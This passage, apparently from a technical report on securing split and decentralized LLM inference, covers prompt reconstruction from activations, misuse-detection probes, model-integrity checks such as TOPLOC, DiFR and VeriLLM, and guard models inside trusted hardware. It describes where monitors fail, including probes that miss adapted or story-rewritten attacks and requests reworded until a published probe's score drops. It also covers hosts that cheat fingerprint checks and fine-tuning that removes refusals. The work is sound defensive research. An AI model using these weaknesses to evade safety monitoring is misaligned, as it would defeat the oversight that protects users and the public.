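According to Cunningham, each extra layer kept on the client adds only about 3 milliseconds per token, compared with about 100 milliseconds for a network round trip. But the table shows that keeping more layers on the client protects best against attackers with few resources. The client also has to keep extra layers at both ends of the model, because the activations that the cloud sends back are as close to the text of the answer as the ones it receives are to the text of the prompt.

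Adding noise to the activations hides the text only at levels that also damage the model's output. On the smallest Qwen3 model, Fan and Wang still recovered 87% of tokens from general questions at a noise level of 0.1. At a level of 1, recovery fell to 3%, but when asked why some people enjoy horror movies, the model discussed whether an investment would be profitable. Luo and colleagues found the same tradeoff with noise designed to give a formal privacy guarantee, which cut recovery on GPT-2 from over 94% to 7% or less but reduced the output to repetitive nonsense. They also cite an encryption method that hides the activations completely but takes 14 minutes to produce one token with a 7-billion-weight Llama model.

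Fan and Wang's own defense does better by choosing which activation values the client deletes. The host still recovered 86% of tokens when the client deleted the smaller half of the values, but 31% when the client deleted the half whose loss hurt reconstruction most. Fan and Wang report that the second approach reduced answer quality only slightly.

### How a probe works

A host that only wants to know whether a request is harmful does not need the exact words. It can use a probe, a small classifier that reads activations instead of text. Building one takes four steps:

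1. Collect conversations and label them as harmful or harmless under a written policy.
2. Run them through the model without changing its weights, and save each token's activations at a chosen layer.
3. Train the classifier to predict the labels from the saved activations.
4. Use separate conversations to set an alert threshold, according to how many false alarms are acceptable.

The simplest version is a linear probe. For token $t$ at boundary $k$, it computes

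$$s_t=\sigma\big(w^\top h_{k,t}+b\big)$$

where $h_{k,t}$ is the token's activations, $w$ holds one learned weight for each of their values, $b$ is an offset and $\sigma$ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. For Llama 3 70B, such a probe would consist of 8,193 numbers. The model has to compute $h_{k,t}$ anyway, so the probe adds almost no work, and it can raise an alert before the answer is finished.

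The token scores must then be combined into one decision, and averaging them fails on long prompts. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, hid requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts that were mostly computer code and close to a million tokens long. A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of them, because a few suspicious tokens barely change the average. The design they chose, which averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest result, missed 3%. Relying on the highest-scoring individual tokens can cause too many false alarms, because a long prompt has many tokens that could trigger one. One such variant caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts.

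### What probes catch and what they cost

Anthropic's 2025 paper *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that linear probes performed as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, while adding virtually no computation.

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared their chosen probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model they prompted to classify the same requests. The probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run.

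| Test | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long harmless prompts wrongly flagged | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks built up over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks (prompts designed to evade safeguards) missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
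| Attacks that an AI had rewritten as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe worked well against known tricks but poorly against new ones. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense. They got their best results by combining the two classifiers, with the probe deciding the clear cases and passing the rest, about 8% of requests, to the language model. According to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use this kind of setup.

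A more recent probe retains some information from earlier in the conversation. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained it on Beam, a Reflection AI model. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and reads one layer. Its training data contained over a million passages from long sessions in which the model used tools. Another AI model labeled the passages by answering a fixed set of policy questions.

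With a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a general language model that read the text, caught 72.7%. With a stricter threshold, meant to flag at most 1% of harmless sessions, the probe caught only 65% of harmful passages. It still caught 80% of harmful sessions, because a single alert is enough to flag a session. On short standalone requests, the text-reading models did better at low false-alarm rates. At the stricter setting, the probe wrongly flagged 2% of harmless security requests, compared with 0.13% for Kimi K3, though it also caught more of the harmful ones.

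Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had got past Beam's safeguards. When they counted only the attacks that the probe failed to flag, the attackers' success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attackers had never faced the probe, so they could not have adapted to it. Even so, the probe missed at least one successful attack on 16 of the 88 harmful tasks.

With 64 users, running the probe on an extra graphics card reduced Beam's output speed by 0.6%. Without the extra card, the reduction was 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. A volunteer with a single gaming card would also have no extra card for the probe, but would run a much smaller share of a model.

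### Probes on a host with only some layers

A probe can work with a single layer, so a host that runs only part of the model can still use one. Kramár and colleagues used a layer from the middle of the model. If four machines each hold a quarter of Llama 3 70B, the operator of the second or third has the activations that such a probe needs. That operator can also get training data by sending labeled requests through the network as an ordinary client, much as the attacker in Luo and colleagues' study did. With open weights and enough hardware, it could produce the same data offline.

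The harder problem is that a probe fits one model's activations. Alfano and colleagues describe theirs as specific to its target model and leave open whether it transfers to other deployed systems. A developer that updates its model can retrain the probe before release, but a host running middle layers may not know that the earlier layers have changed. If another operator loads a fine-tuned copy, the activations shift and the probe keeps producing scores with unmeasured error rates.

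Petals makes checking content even harder because clients can add their own parts to the model, servers can switch layers, and activations are compressed in transit. A host would need a probe for every layer it might serve, trained on activations compressed in the same way. It could also send a fixed set of labeled requests through the network every day and compare the probe's scores. From a sudden shift in the scores, the host could tell that something upstream had changed, but not that a particular client was using its own additions.

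A developer could spare hosts this work by publishing a probe for each layer along with the weights. But an attacker with a copy of the model could then run the probes on their own machine and reword a request until the score dropped below the threshold.

A middle host also can't pass uncertain cases to a language model by itself. Google DeepMind can because it has the text. The host would need help from the client or a gateway, and a gateway with the text could have checked it directly. Without such a gateway, the host has only the probe's result as grounds for refusing a request, and refusing achieves little in Petals unless the other servers for those layers also run probes.

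### The conflict between monitoring and privacy

A host that can run a probe can also save the activations and reconstruct the prompt. Both happen on the host's machine, so the client cannot tell which is happening. The main practical difference is that reconstruction takes more computing time. Fan and Wang needed about seven minutes on a gaming card to reconstruct one short prompt from Qwen3-8B, so a million such prompts would keep one card busy for about 5,000 days. At that speed, a host could spy on one person but not on everybody. A trained classifier like that of Luo and colleagues is faster, so privacy should not depend on reconstruction being slow.

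Defenses against reconstruction could also make the probe less reliable. Adding noise or deleting values changes the activations the probe was trained on. An organization would also change them by fine-tuning its local layers and keeping the new weights private, as Cunningham suggests. A hospital and a malware author could use the same defense, and the host could not tell them apart. If a network banned these defenses so that hosts could monitor activations, hosts could also read the hospital's prompts.

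Privacy defenses may not completely prevent content monitoring. For the answer to stay useful, the altered activations must still contain enough information about what the user wants for the remaining layers to use, and a probe trained on such activations might detect that information too. Detecting that a request concerns malware takes less detail than recovering a patient's name, so a defense could hide the exact words and still leave the topic detectable. Fan and Wang evaluated their defense on privacy, answer quality and computing overhead, so whether a probe would work on the activations it alters remains an open question.

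### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a network handles one million requests, 100 of them harmful, and the check catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It would flag 90 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the alerts would be real.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of requests is harmful, the check catches a share $r$ of those and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, then

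$$\text{share of alerts that are real}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}.$$

The false-alarm rate in this example is lower than most that the probe studies measured. With Kramár and colleagues' figures for short attacks and ordinary coding requests, a million requests would give 91 true alerts and about 7,000 false ones, so about 1% of alerts would be real. Alfano and colleagues' probe did better, flagging only 0.09% of ordinary coding sessions at its stricter setting. With its 80% detection rate for sessions, about 8% of alerts would again be real.

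For half the alerts to be real at this level of misuse, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 11,000. Alfano and colleagues ran their text-reading classifiers on 3,217 harmless sessions, and some flagged none, but the true false-alarm rate for those classifiers could still be as high as 0.12%. Being reasonably confident of a rate of 1 in 11,000 would require over 30,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm.

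A second check that kept 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones would cut the original 1,090 alerts to 81 true and 10 false ones, so 89% would be real. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, because a security student's homework can look suspicious to both. The second check also requires someone with access to the text. If a person spent three minutes on each of the 1,090 alerts, the review would take about 55 hours, which a company can pay for but a volunteer hosting a few layers probably won't do.

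Adding more hosts with probes does not solve the problem by itself. If four hosts in a chain each wrongly flag 0.1% of requests, and any one of them can block a request, together they could block up to 4,000 harmless requests per million. If all four must agree to block a request, false alarms fall, but one dishonest host can let everything through by never flagging a request.

The response to an alert should depend on these numbers. In the original example, suspending every flagged user would penalize about 11 innocent people for each guilty one, assuming each request came from a different person. A second check would only briefly delay the innocent users.

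The share of harmful requests may also be higher in an open network, especially if it attracts people whom other providers have banned. If 1 in 100 requests were harmful, the same check would give 9,000 true alerts and 990 false ones, so about 90% of alerts would be real. A middle host cannot easily find out what share of its alerts are real, because it would have to read the flagged requests.

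## Verifying that an untrusted host ran the promised model

Anyone who monitors a split system has to assume that the hosts run the model they advertise. A probe fitted to one model gives unreliable scores on another, and a developer's safety tests apply only to the model they tested. An integrity check tests whether the promised model and software ran unaltered.

### Why a host might change the model

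A host that doesn't deliver what it promised is usually trying to save money. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways to do this without changing the model name. A provider can switch to a smaller model when demand is high, skip layers, drop the early part of a long conversation, cut the reasoning budget or return a stored answer to a similar question. It can also use quantization, which means storing the weights in a lower-precision format (*Jagged Robustness*, 2026). Llama 3 70B takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per weight, which requires two 80 GB graphics cards, but at 4 bits it takes up 35 GB and fits on one.

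A host that runs only part of a model can cheat on that part. An operator assigned 20 of the model's 80 blocks could run only 15 and save a quarter of its work, and the activations it passed on would still have the right size. Other hosts may want to change the model's answers, for example by adding a hidden instruction that promotes a product or by fine-tuning the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

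Some hosts appear to run a different model from the one they promise. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini in regions where the developers do not sell them. They sent crafted questions to 24 endpoints at three of these resellers and compared the answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints failed this identity test, and three more differed substantially from the official model. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a failed test is evidence of substitution but not proof, and that the three resellers may not represent the rest of the market.

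The endpoints also differed in safety, with harmfulness scores ranging from slightly below the official model's score to nearly double it. A business that relied on the official model's safety tests could therefore have been using a much less safe model.

Quantizing a model, even just to save memory, can change what it refuses. According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), quantization usually weakens safety but sometimes makes a model refuse more often. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that earlier studies found mixed results for compressing a finished model, but more consistent harm when the compression is part of training. In one of those studies, quantization made models more resistant to attacks transferred from other models but more vulnerable to direct ones. Since the effect is hard to predict, a host serving a compressed model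 should test that version and advertise it as compressed.

Some deviations are accidental. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that stopped the most likely tokens from being chosen, so some English prompts got Thai or Chinese characters in reply. The bug went unnoticed for weeks. Integrity checks can also catch such faults, so honest hosts have a reason to want them.

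### Why honest machines disagree

The obvious check is to run the same request on a trusted machine and compare the answers. It doesn't work well, because honest machines often give different answers. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With four significant digits, for example,

$$(1000+0.4)+0.4=1000,\qquad 1000+(0.4+0.4)=1001.$$

Graphics cards add numbers in an order that depends on the type of card, the software and how many other requests they are processing, and the order affects how the result is rounded. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the software picks, and with it the rest of the answer. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that sent one prompt 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion weights and got 80 different answers, even though the software always picked the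 most likely token.

To keep one rounding difference from spoiling the whole comparison, verifiers can feed the prompt and the host's answer into the model together and compare the results position by position, instead of generating their own answer. They still need a tolerance for rounding that is wide enough to accept results from honest hosts on different machines but narrow enough to reject those from a compressed model. On identical hardware, special software can remove most of the differences and allow an exact comparison, but volunteers rarely own identical hardware.

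### Re-running a sample of requests

The simplest integrity check takes four steps:

1. The host answers requests and keeps each prompt, answer and set of settings.
2. Once the answers are fixed, a verifier picks some of the requests at random.
3. The verifier runs each prompt and answer through its own copy of the model in a single pass.
4. At each position, it tests whether its copy would have picked the host's token, allowing for rounding.

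At temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token, the host sends only the answer. The verifier needs all the weights, so the check suits open-weight models and developers who want to audit their own hosts. Checking is faster than generating the answer again because the verifier processes all the tokens at once, which Karvonen and colleagues say often gives three to five times the throughput.

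Most real use adds some randomness to the choice of tokens, so a host could beat the check by running the promised model only at temperature zero and a cheaper one the rest of the time.

### TOPLOC: fingerprints of activations

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the host send a compact fingerprint of its activations along with the answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the last layer's full activations would take 8,192 bytes per token. Instead, the host records only the 128 largest values, which rounding disturbs less than small ones, and does so once every 32 tokens. It encodes the positions and values together as a polynomial, which reduces the fingerprint to 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token.

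The verifier again needs all the weights. It runs the prompt and answer through the model in one pass and compares the largest values it computes with the fingerprint. A computer stores each number as an exponent, which gives its scale, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. TOPLOC rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. It also rejects the answer if, among the values whose exponents match, the digits differ too much on average.

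| Comparison | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Honest runs on different graphics cards and software | 28 at most |
| Host added a hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| Host ran a different model | At least 125 |

Ong and colleagues had no false alarms and no misses in these tests. With a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model, the fingerprint added 0.26 milliseconds per token to the host's work, and each check took the verifier 81 milliseconds. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a project that used TOPLOC on machines it did not control, reports that a check can be up to 100 times faster than generating the answer. This speedup is far larger than Karvonen and colleagues' figure, probably because it depends on how efficiently the host was generating text.

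Smaller changes are harder to detect. Ong and colleagues say that 8-bit and 16-bit inference are so similar that TOPLOC may tell them apart only when the host and verifier use the same hardware and software. Slight fine-tuning is also hard to detect, and fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's fixed limits missed small changes such as quantization, but a classifier trained on the fingerprints detected 4-bit quantization from a few tokens.

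A valid fingerprint shows that the promised model processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. A host could have a small model write the answer, run the promised large model over it once and send a genuine fingerprint. The answer might then fulfil a request that the large model would have refused.

### DiFR: comparing the tokens

Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, checks the host's choice of tokens. Normally, a dishonest host can blame an odd token on chance because sampling is random. Token-DiFR removes that excuse by having the host and verifier use the same random seed.

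For each token $i$ in the vocabulary, the model produces a score $\ell_i$. The software adds a random number $g_i$, multiplied by the temperature $T$, and picks the token with the highest total. With the same weights and seed, the verifier can calculate these totals itself. If the verifier's choice is token $v$ and the host's is token $h$, the difference at that position is

$$\delta=(\ell_v+Tg_v)-(\ell_h+Tg_h).$$

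The score for each token is zero when the host's token matches the verifier's, small when rounding changed the choice between nearly tied tokens, and large when the host's token was unlikely to be chosen. The verifier caps extreme scores, averages the scores over many tokens, and compares the result with honest runs.

The host sends no extra data, and over 98% of tokens match exactly. Karvonen and colleagues tested how well the scores separated honest from altered runs on three models with up to 30 billion weights, while flagging at most 1% of honest runs. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly from 300 tokens. When the host compressed only the cache of intermediate results, reliable detection took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A verifier can gather that many from several answers, but it then learns about the host's general conduct rather than any one answer.

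Mixed hardware makes small changes harder to detect. On the largest model, Token-DiFR's standard score could no longer reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 once the honest runs came from different types of graphics card. One widely used software library differed from the others about as much as a compressed cache did, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of the honest group. Error rates therefore depend on which differences the evaluator accepts as honest.

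If the host won't share its seed, the verifier can only test whether the tokens are about as likely as they should be under the promised model. Detecting changes such as quantization this way takes roughly five to ten times as many samples as it would with the seed, and a host can defeat the test by adjusting the temperature.

A second version, Activation-DiFR, works without a shared seed. The host and verifier use the same random matrix to shrink each token's activations to a few numbers, and the verifier measures the distance between the two results. Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization from two tokens, with 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC. Like TOPLOC, it can't show that the model wrote the text, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both versions of DiFR where the stakes are high.

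### Checks for customers without the weights

A customer of a closed model can't use TOPLOC or DiFR, because they require the model's weights. If the customer buys access through a reseller, they can compare the reseller's answers with those from the developer's own service. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes such a test, which uses at most a few hundred tokens of output. A reseller that recognizes the test questions could send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one, so the questions need to change and to look like ordinary ones.

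These comparisons are less sensitive than checks that use the weights. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes a statistical test that compares a service's answers with samples from the reference model, using an average of ten samples per prompt. The test's median detection rate across a range of alterations was 77.4%. A customer who suspects the developer itself has no independent reference and can only look for changes in the answers over time.

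### VeriLLM: verification among the nodes

TOPLOC and DiFR also need a verifier that everyone trusts. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VeriLLM*, share that job among the machines that host a split model. Each verifier needs the weights only for the layers it already hosts. The process has five steps:

1. Several machines hold each stretch of layers. A random draw that anyone can check picks one to do the work and others to verify it.
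2. The working machine signs a hash of its output, a short code that no other set of activations could realistically match. A coordinator stores the activations.
3. When the answer is finished, each verifier receives the activations that entered its stretch and runs its layers over the whole sequence in one pass.
4. The verifiers publish hashes of their own results. A second random draw then picks values that they must reveal, so a verifier that skipped the work has nothing valid to show.
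5. A program on a blockchain counts the verdicts, pays those in the majority and takes money from the deposits of the others.

VeriLLM compares exponents and digits, much as TOPLOC does. With the limits Wang and colleagues chose, it rejected 1.9% of honest runs and missed 0.15% of attacks. A stricter limit on exponents reduced missed attacks to 0.03% but raised false rejections to 5.2%.

Wang and colleagues put the overhead of verification at about 1% of inference. Their timings for a 7-billion-weight model suggest a higher figure, since verification and the blockchain steps took 48 milliseconds out of 1.37 seconds, or 3.5%. Those timings measure delay, so they leave out the extra computing that each additional verifier does in parallel.

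VeriLLM's design assumes that most verifiers in the network are honest. Even then, a small committee can have a dishonest majority. If 30% of verifiers are dishonest, this happens in about 22% of randomly chosen committees of three. A host or verifier that disputes the verdict can ask for a larger committee. Wang and colleagues' formula calls for 58 verifiers to reach the right verdict 99% of the time in this example, so disputes take much more computation. An operator could also try to gain a majority by registering many machines, which VeriLLM discourages by requiring a deposit for each.

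Verification also gives more operators access to the prompt. Verifiers of the first layers receive the full prompt and answer, and verifiers of later layers receive activations from which they may be able to reconstruct the text. With three verifiers for each stretch of layers, four operators per stretch have this access instead of one.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a host ran a particular model without revealing the weights. The host first publishes a commitment, a hash that fixes the weights. With each answer, it then sends a proof that those weights produced the answer. To check the proof, the verifier needs only the commitment, the request and the answer.

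Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Suppose a host claims that $C$ is the product of two large matrices, $A$ and $B$. The verifier can pick a random list of numbers $r$ and test whether

$$Cr=A(Br).$$

This check takes about $n^2$ steps for matrices with $n$ rows and columns, whereas ordinary multiplication takes about $n^3$. A wrong $C$ is very unlikely to pass. Proof systems for language models extend the idea to every layer and use the commitment so that the verifier doesn't need the weights.

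Producing a proof takes much longer than checking it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, an earlier system, on a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model. The proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check. Ong and colleagues give 803 seconds as the time to check a zkLLM proof for a 13-billion-weight model, but Karvonen and colleagues give the same figure as the time to produce one, which fits these measurements better.

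More recent systems handle larger models. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved Qwen2.5-32B's inference over a sequence of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics card, for about 6 cents. Across the models and lengths tested, a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as the inference. Checking a proof took 19 to 56 seconds on a single processor core, and the chance of a false proof passing is negligible. Sable does not hide the weights, so it suits open-weight models.

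Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. Solberg reports that it works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights, but that by default each proof covers only one token. According to Song, proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary pass over the same text.

Both systems work with whole numbers, so the host has to convert the model to an integer version and serve that. For Qwen2.5-32B, Sable's integer version agreed with the original on the most likely token at only 86.3% of positions. Two converted Qwen3 models scored within two percentage points of the originals on standard knowledge and math tests. A valid proof shows that the host ran the integer version, which isn't the model the developer tested, so the developer would need to repeat the safety tests on the integer version.

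Song's own design avoids the conversion by proving randomly chosen parts of the ordinary computation. At its default settings, a host could skip just under half of the work on every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would need more than six times as many samples. Song argues that realistic cheating, such as swapping the whole model, affects nearly all of the computation. The system has produced complete proofs for a model with 0.6 billion weights, but one proof took 450 seconds of graphics-card time.

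The other main way to check a closed model is attestation from isolated hardware, which requires trust in the chip's manufacturer.

### How many requests to check

A verifier doesn't need to check every request. If it checks a random share $q$, the probability of catching a host that cheats $n$ times is

$$P=1-(1-q)^n.$$

If a verifier checks a random 1% of requests, the probability of catching a host that cheats on 300 requests at least once is $1-0.99^{300}\approx 0.95$. If each check detects only half of the cheating it examines, the probability falls to 78%. A host that cheats only once escapes at least 99% of the time.

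Sampling also makes expensive methods more affordable. If a proof costs 45 times as much as inference, requiring the host to produce one for 1% of requests would add 45% to the cost of inference.

A penalty can make cheating unprofitable even when most of it goes unnoticed. Suppose the host gains $g$ from each cheat that escapes and pays $S$ for each one that a verifier catches. The average result per cheat is $(1-q)g-qS$, so cheating loses money when

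$$qS>(1-q)g.$$

If a verifier checks 1% of requests, the penalty for cheating has to be more than 99 times the gain to deter it. If quantizing the model saves a host a tenth of a cent per request, a penalty of ten cents is enough.

The calculation assumes that the host can't predict which requests the verifier will check and must commit to each answer before finding out. It also assumes that the checks are always correct. If a verifier checked 100 of an honest host's 10,000 answers, the host would pay about two undeserved penalties at VeriLLM's false rejection rate of 1.9%.

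Someone also has to be able to collect the penalty. A host that can disappear and return under another name risks only the deposit it has paid. Zhang and colleagues identified 17 shadow APIs, of which 15 were operated by individuals without a verifiable identity and four have since shut down.

Finally, the calculation covers only cheating that saves the host small amounts of money. A host may gain much more than a tenth of a cent by selling answers the promised model would refuse to give, or by corrupting one important answer. When a single wrong answer could do serious harm, random sampling is not enough, and the verifier should check every answer before anyone acts on it.

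### Finding the faulty machine

When one company runs the whole model, a failed check points to that company, but in a chain of four machines it doesn't show which machine was at fault. TOPLOC, for example, takes its fingerprint from the last layer, which runs on machine 4, so a fault on machine 2 would show up in machine 4's fingerprint.

To locate the fault, the verifier needs a record of what passed between the machines. To check machine 2, for example, it runs that machine's layers on the activations the machine received and compares the result with what the machine sent. It uses the recorded input because machine 2 may have correctly processed bad data from machine 1. The verifier can test the other machines the same way.

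The records also need signatures. Suppose machine 1's operator claims to have sent correct activations, and machine 2's operator claims to have received bad ones. Without signatures, the verifier can't tell whether one of them is lying or the connection corrupted the data. In VeriLLM, the machine that produced the activations signs their hash, and the coordinator adds its own signature before passing them on, so neither one's operator can later change their account of what was sent.

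These records take up a lot of space. In the earlier example of Llama 3 70B with a 2,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, each of the four machines receives about 41 MB of inputs, for a total of about 164 MB per request. A hash takes up only a few bytes, but nobody can re-run a layer from one. A network could delete the activations after the period for checks and disputes ended, which would also limit how long they could expose the prompt. In Petals, the record would also have to show which server handled each token, because servers can change partway through an answer.

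Even complete records don't settle every case, because comparing them still requires a tolerance for rounding. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Blind Spots of Detection* that checks with this tolerance can miss a harmful deviation or attribute it to an honest machine. A single failed comparison is therefore a reason to stop sending work to a machine while someone investigates, but not to confiscate its deposit. Identifying the machine also doesn't establish who caused the fault.

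### Correct computation and permitted use

An integrity check doesn't show whether the use was allowed. If a user asks an open-weight model for working malware and the model provides it, the answer would pass every check described here, because the host ran the promised model on the request it received. Integrity checks can protect only the refusals that a developer built into the model.

A network can verify that every answer came from the promised model and still serve large numbers of prohibited requests. To find those requests, someone also has to check the content. A verifier that re-runs whole requests already has the prompt and the answer, so it could run a guard model on them at the same time.

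## Running safety checks where the host cannot read the text

A verifier that re-runs requests has to read them. So does a gateway or host that runs a guard model, a separate classifier that sorts text into allowed and forbidden. Some systems try to hide the text from every operator that handles it. In those systems, a content check has to run on a machine whose operator cannot read the text, and an outsider needs a way to confirm that the check ran.

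Most of these systems use isolated hardware, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE). Customers cannot see what is running inside, so the hardware also issues attestations, signed certificates that identify the code.

### From source code to an encrypted prompt

Designs differ in detail, but most follow this order:

1. The provider publishes its source code and a fingerprint (a hash) of the program built from it.
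2. The provider starts the program in a TEE. The processor takes its own fingerprint of what it loaded, and the program creates two keys, a public one and a private one that never leaves the TEE.
3. The client sends a random number. The hardware returns a certificate with the fingerprint, the random number and the public key, signed in a way that the client can trace to the chip's manufacturer.
4. The client checks the signature and the random number, and compares the fingerprint with the published one.
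5. If everything matches, the client encrypts its prompt with the public key. Only the program in the TEE can decrypt it, and the program encrypts the answer before sending it back.

The comparison in step 4 depends on outsiders being able to build exactly the same program, with the same fingerprint, from the source code. If they can't, they know that some fixed program is running but not that it is the one they read. When the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed Meta's system, it rated this problem high severity because changing a single instruction could be enough to add a backdoor.

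The random number shows that the certificate is new. Trail of Bits found that Meta's certificates lacked this protection, so someone who extracted a key from one machine could have kept using its old certificate indefinitely. Meta has since fixed this.

The client also has to trust the chip. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, September 2026) reported an attack on Intel's and AMD's TEEs by someone who controls the server and can attach a device to its memory. A data center can restrict who touches its machines, but a volunteer in an open network has the machine at home, so a TEE there offers much less protection against its owner.

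When a model is split, the client also needs a valid certificate from every machine that holds a stage, because one unprotected machine would receive activations and might reconstruct the prompt from them.

### Where the guard model goes

*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes the usual arrangement inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). A proxy decrypts each request and passes it to the software that runs the model. A guard model can sit between the two and check requests, and another can check answers before encryption. A probe can read the model's activations in the same TEE, or the guard can have its own TEE.

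The guard reads ordinary text in all these positions, so hiding the text from the host doesn't make the guard less accurate. The difficulty comes after an alert, when a central provider would have a person read the text.

In the simplest design, the program refuses the request, keeps no record of it, and reports nothing. This blocks the answer, but the provider won't know if one customer has tried 500 times. If the program reports the customer's account with each alert, the provider can suspend repeat offenders, but nobody can check whether the alerts were right, so they are a poor basis for suspending anyone when most alerts are false.

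The program could also release flagged text to a reviewer. With the guard in the earlier example, the reviewer would see about 1,000 harmless requests per million. A second check inside the TEE would protect privacy better by reducing that to about 10.

If the program can release any text, the provider could later expand it to release more. The conditions for release should be part of the fingerprinted program, and the program should publish a signed count of how often it releases text. A host may also be able to guess the verdict without any report, because a refusal is usually short and the host can see the size of the encrypted answer unless the program pads it.

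### Confirming that the guard ran

An outside auditor can confirm that a guard is in place without seeing any requests if the program's fingerprint covers the guard. The auditor reads the source code, checks that every route from decryption to answer passes through the guard, builds the program and compares its fingerprint with that of the running program. If only that program has the private key, every request encrypted to the key has to go through the guard. The fingerprint must cover the guard's weights, policy and alert threshold as well as its code. Otherwise the host could keep the guard but set the threshold so high that the guard never refuses anything.

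The program can also issue a receipt for each answer. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built such a system for AI agents on Amazon's cloud. For a request $x$ and an answer $r$, the TEE signs the program's fingerprint together with

$$d=\mathrm{Hash}(x,r).$$

The user has both texts, so they can recompute $d$ to confirm that the receipt belongs to that conversation. Jin and colleagues made 210 attempts to change the guard's code, the receipt or the answer, and verification caught them all. An overseer who has only the receipt can still check the signature and the fingerprint. But anyone can guess a short text by hashing likely candidates, so a private system should include in the hash a random number that only the user and the program know.

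The receipts could help users appeal refusals. A user could show a reviewer the refused request and use the receipt to prove that it was the one the guard checked. The provider would never need access to anyone else's text.

Running in the TEE made responses and guard checks 25% to 38% slower, and each receipt took another tenth of a second. But this setup did not hide the text from the agent's developer, and the guard model, Llama Guard 3, ran outside the TEE. The receipt proved that the program had called the guard, but the verifier had to trust the company running the guard. A system that hides text from its host would need to run the guard inside a TEE too.

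Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe messages in a set of real chat messages, and 41% of its alerts were false. Jin and colleagues warn against presenting a proof that the guard ran as a proof of safety. They also note that publishing a guard lets attackers practice against it. One way to prevent this is to publish only the fingerprint of the guard's weights and let a trusted auditor test the weights in private.

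*KNOX* (2026) extends receipts to agents that take many steps. The hardware signs a statement for each model call and each policy decision. It also signs the policy together with the inputs that produced it, so nobody can substitute a more permissive policy later.

None of this rules out a second, unguarded server. If the weights are secret, the developer can encrypt them and release the key only to machines whose certificates include the guard. Every working copy then has the guard, as long as the TEEs aren't compromised. With an open-weight model, a host can run an unguarded copy on another machine, so an overseer can certify a particular service but not every copy of the model.

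A valid certificate can also belong to a service with no safeguards. On its *Private Inference* page, Phala promises signed receipts and "By construction, no logs", and its models include one labeled "Uncensored". NEAR AI, another private inference company, has removed the refusals from models it sells for security work, though it says it enforces limits elsewhere. Attestation would help customers of these services confirm that nobody was monitoring them.

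### What private cloud systems disclose about abuse

Apple, Meta and Google run private cloud systems for some of their features. Anthropic has published research on the idea, and OpenAI began testing a product in November 2026. These companies' public descriptions cover preventing the provider from reading users' text in far more detail than detecting misuse.

| System | Status | Abuse monitoring described | What outsiders can check |
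|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Announced in 2024, in use | A fraud signal; no content check in the announcement | Some source code and a research environment; builds not fully reproducible in late 2025 |
| Meta's Private Processing | In use for WhatsApp since 2025 | A guard model in its own TEE | Two audit reports; builds only partly reproducible in late 2025 |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Announced in November 2025, in use | None in the announcement | A summary of an outside audit; no source code in late 2025 |
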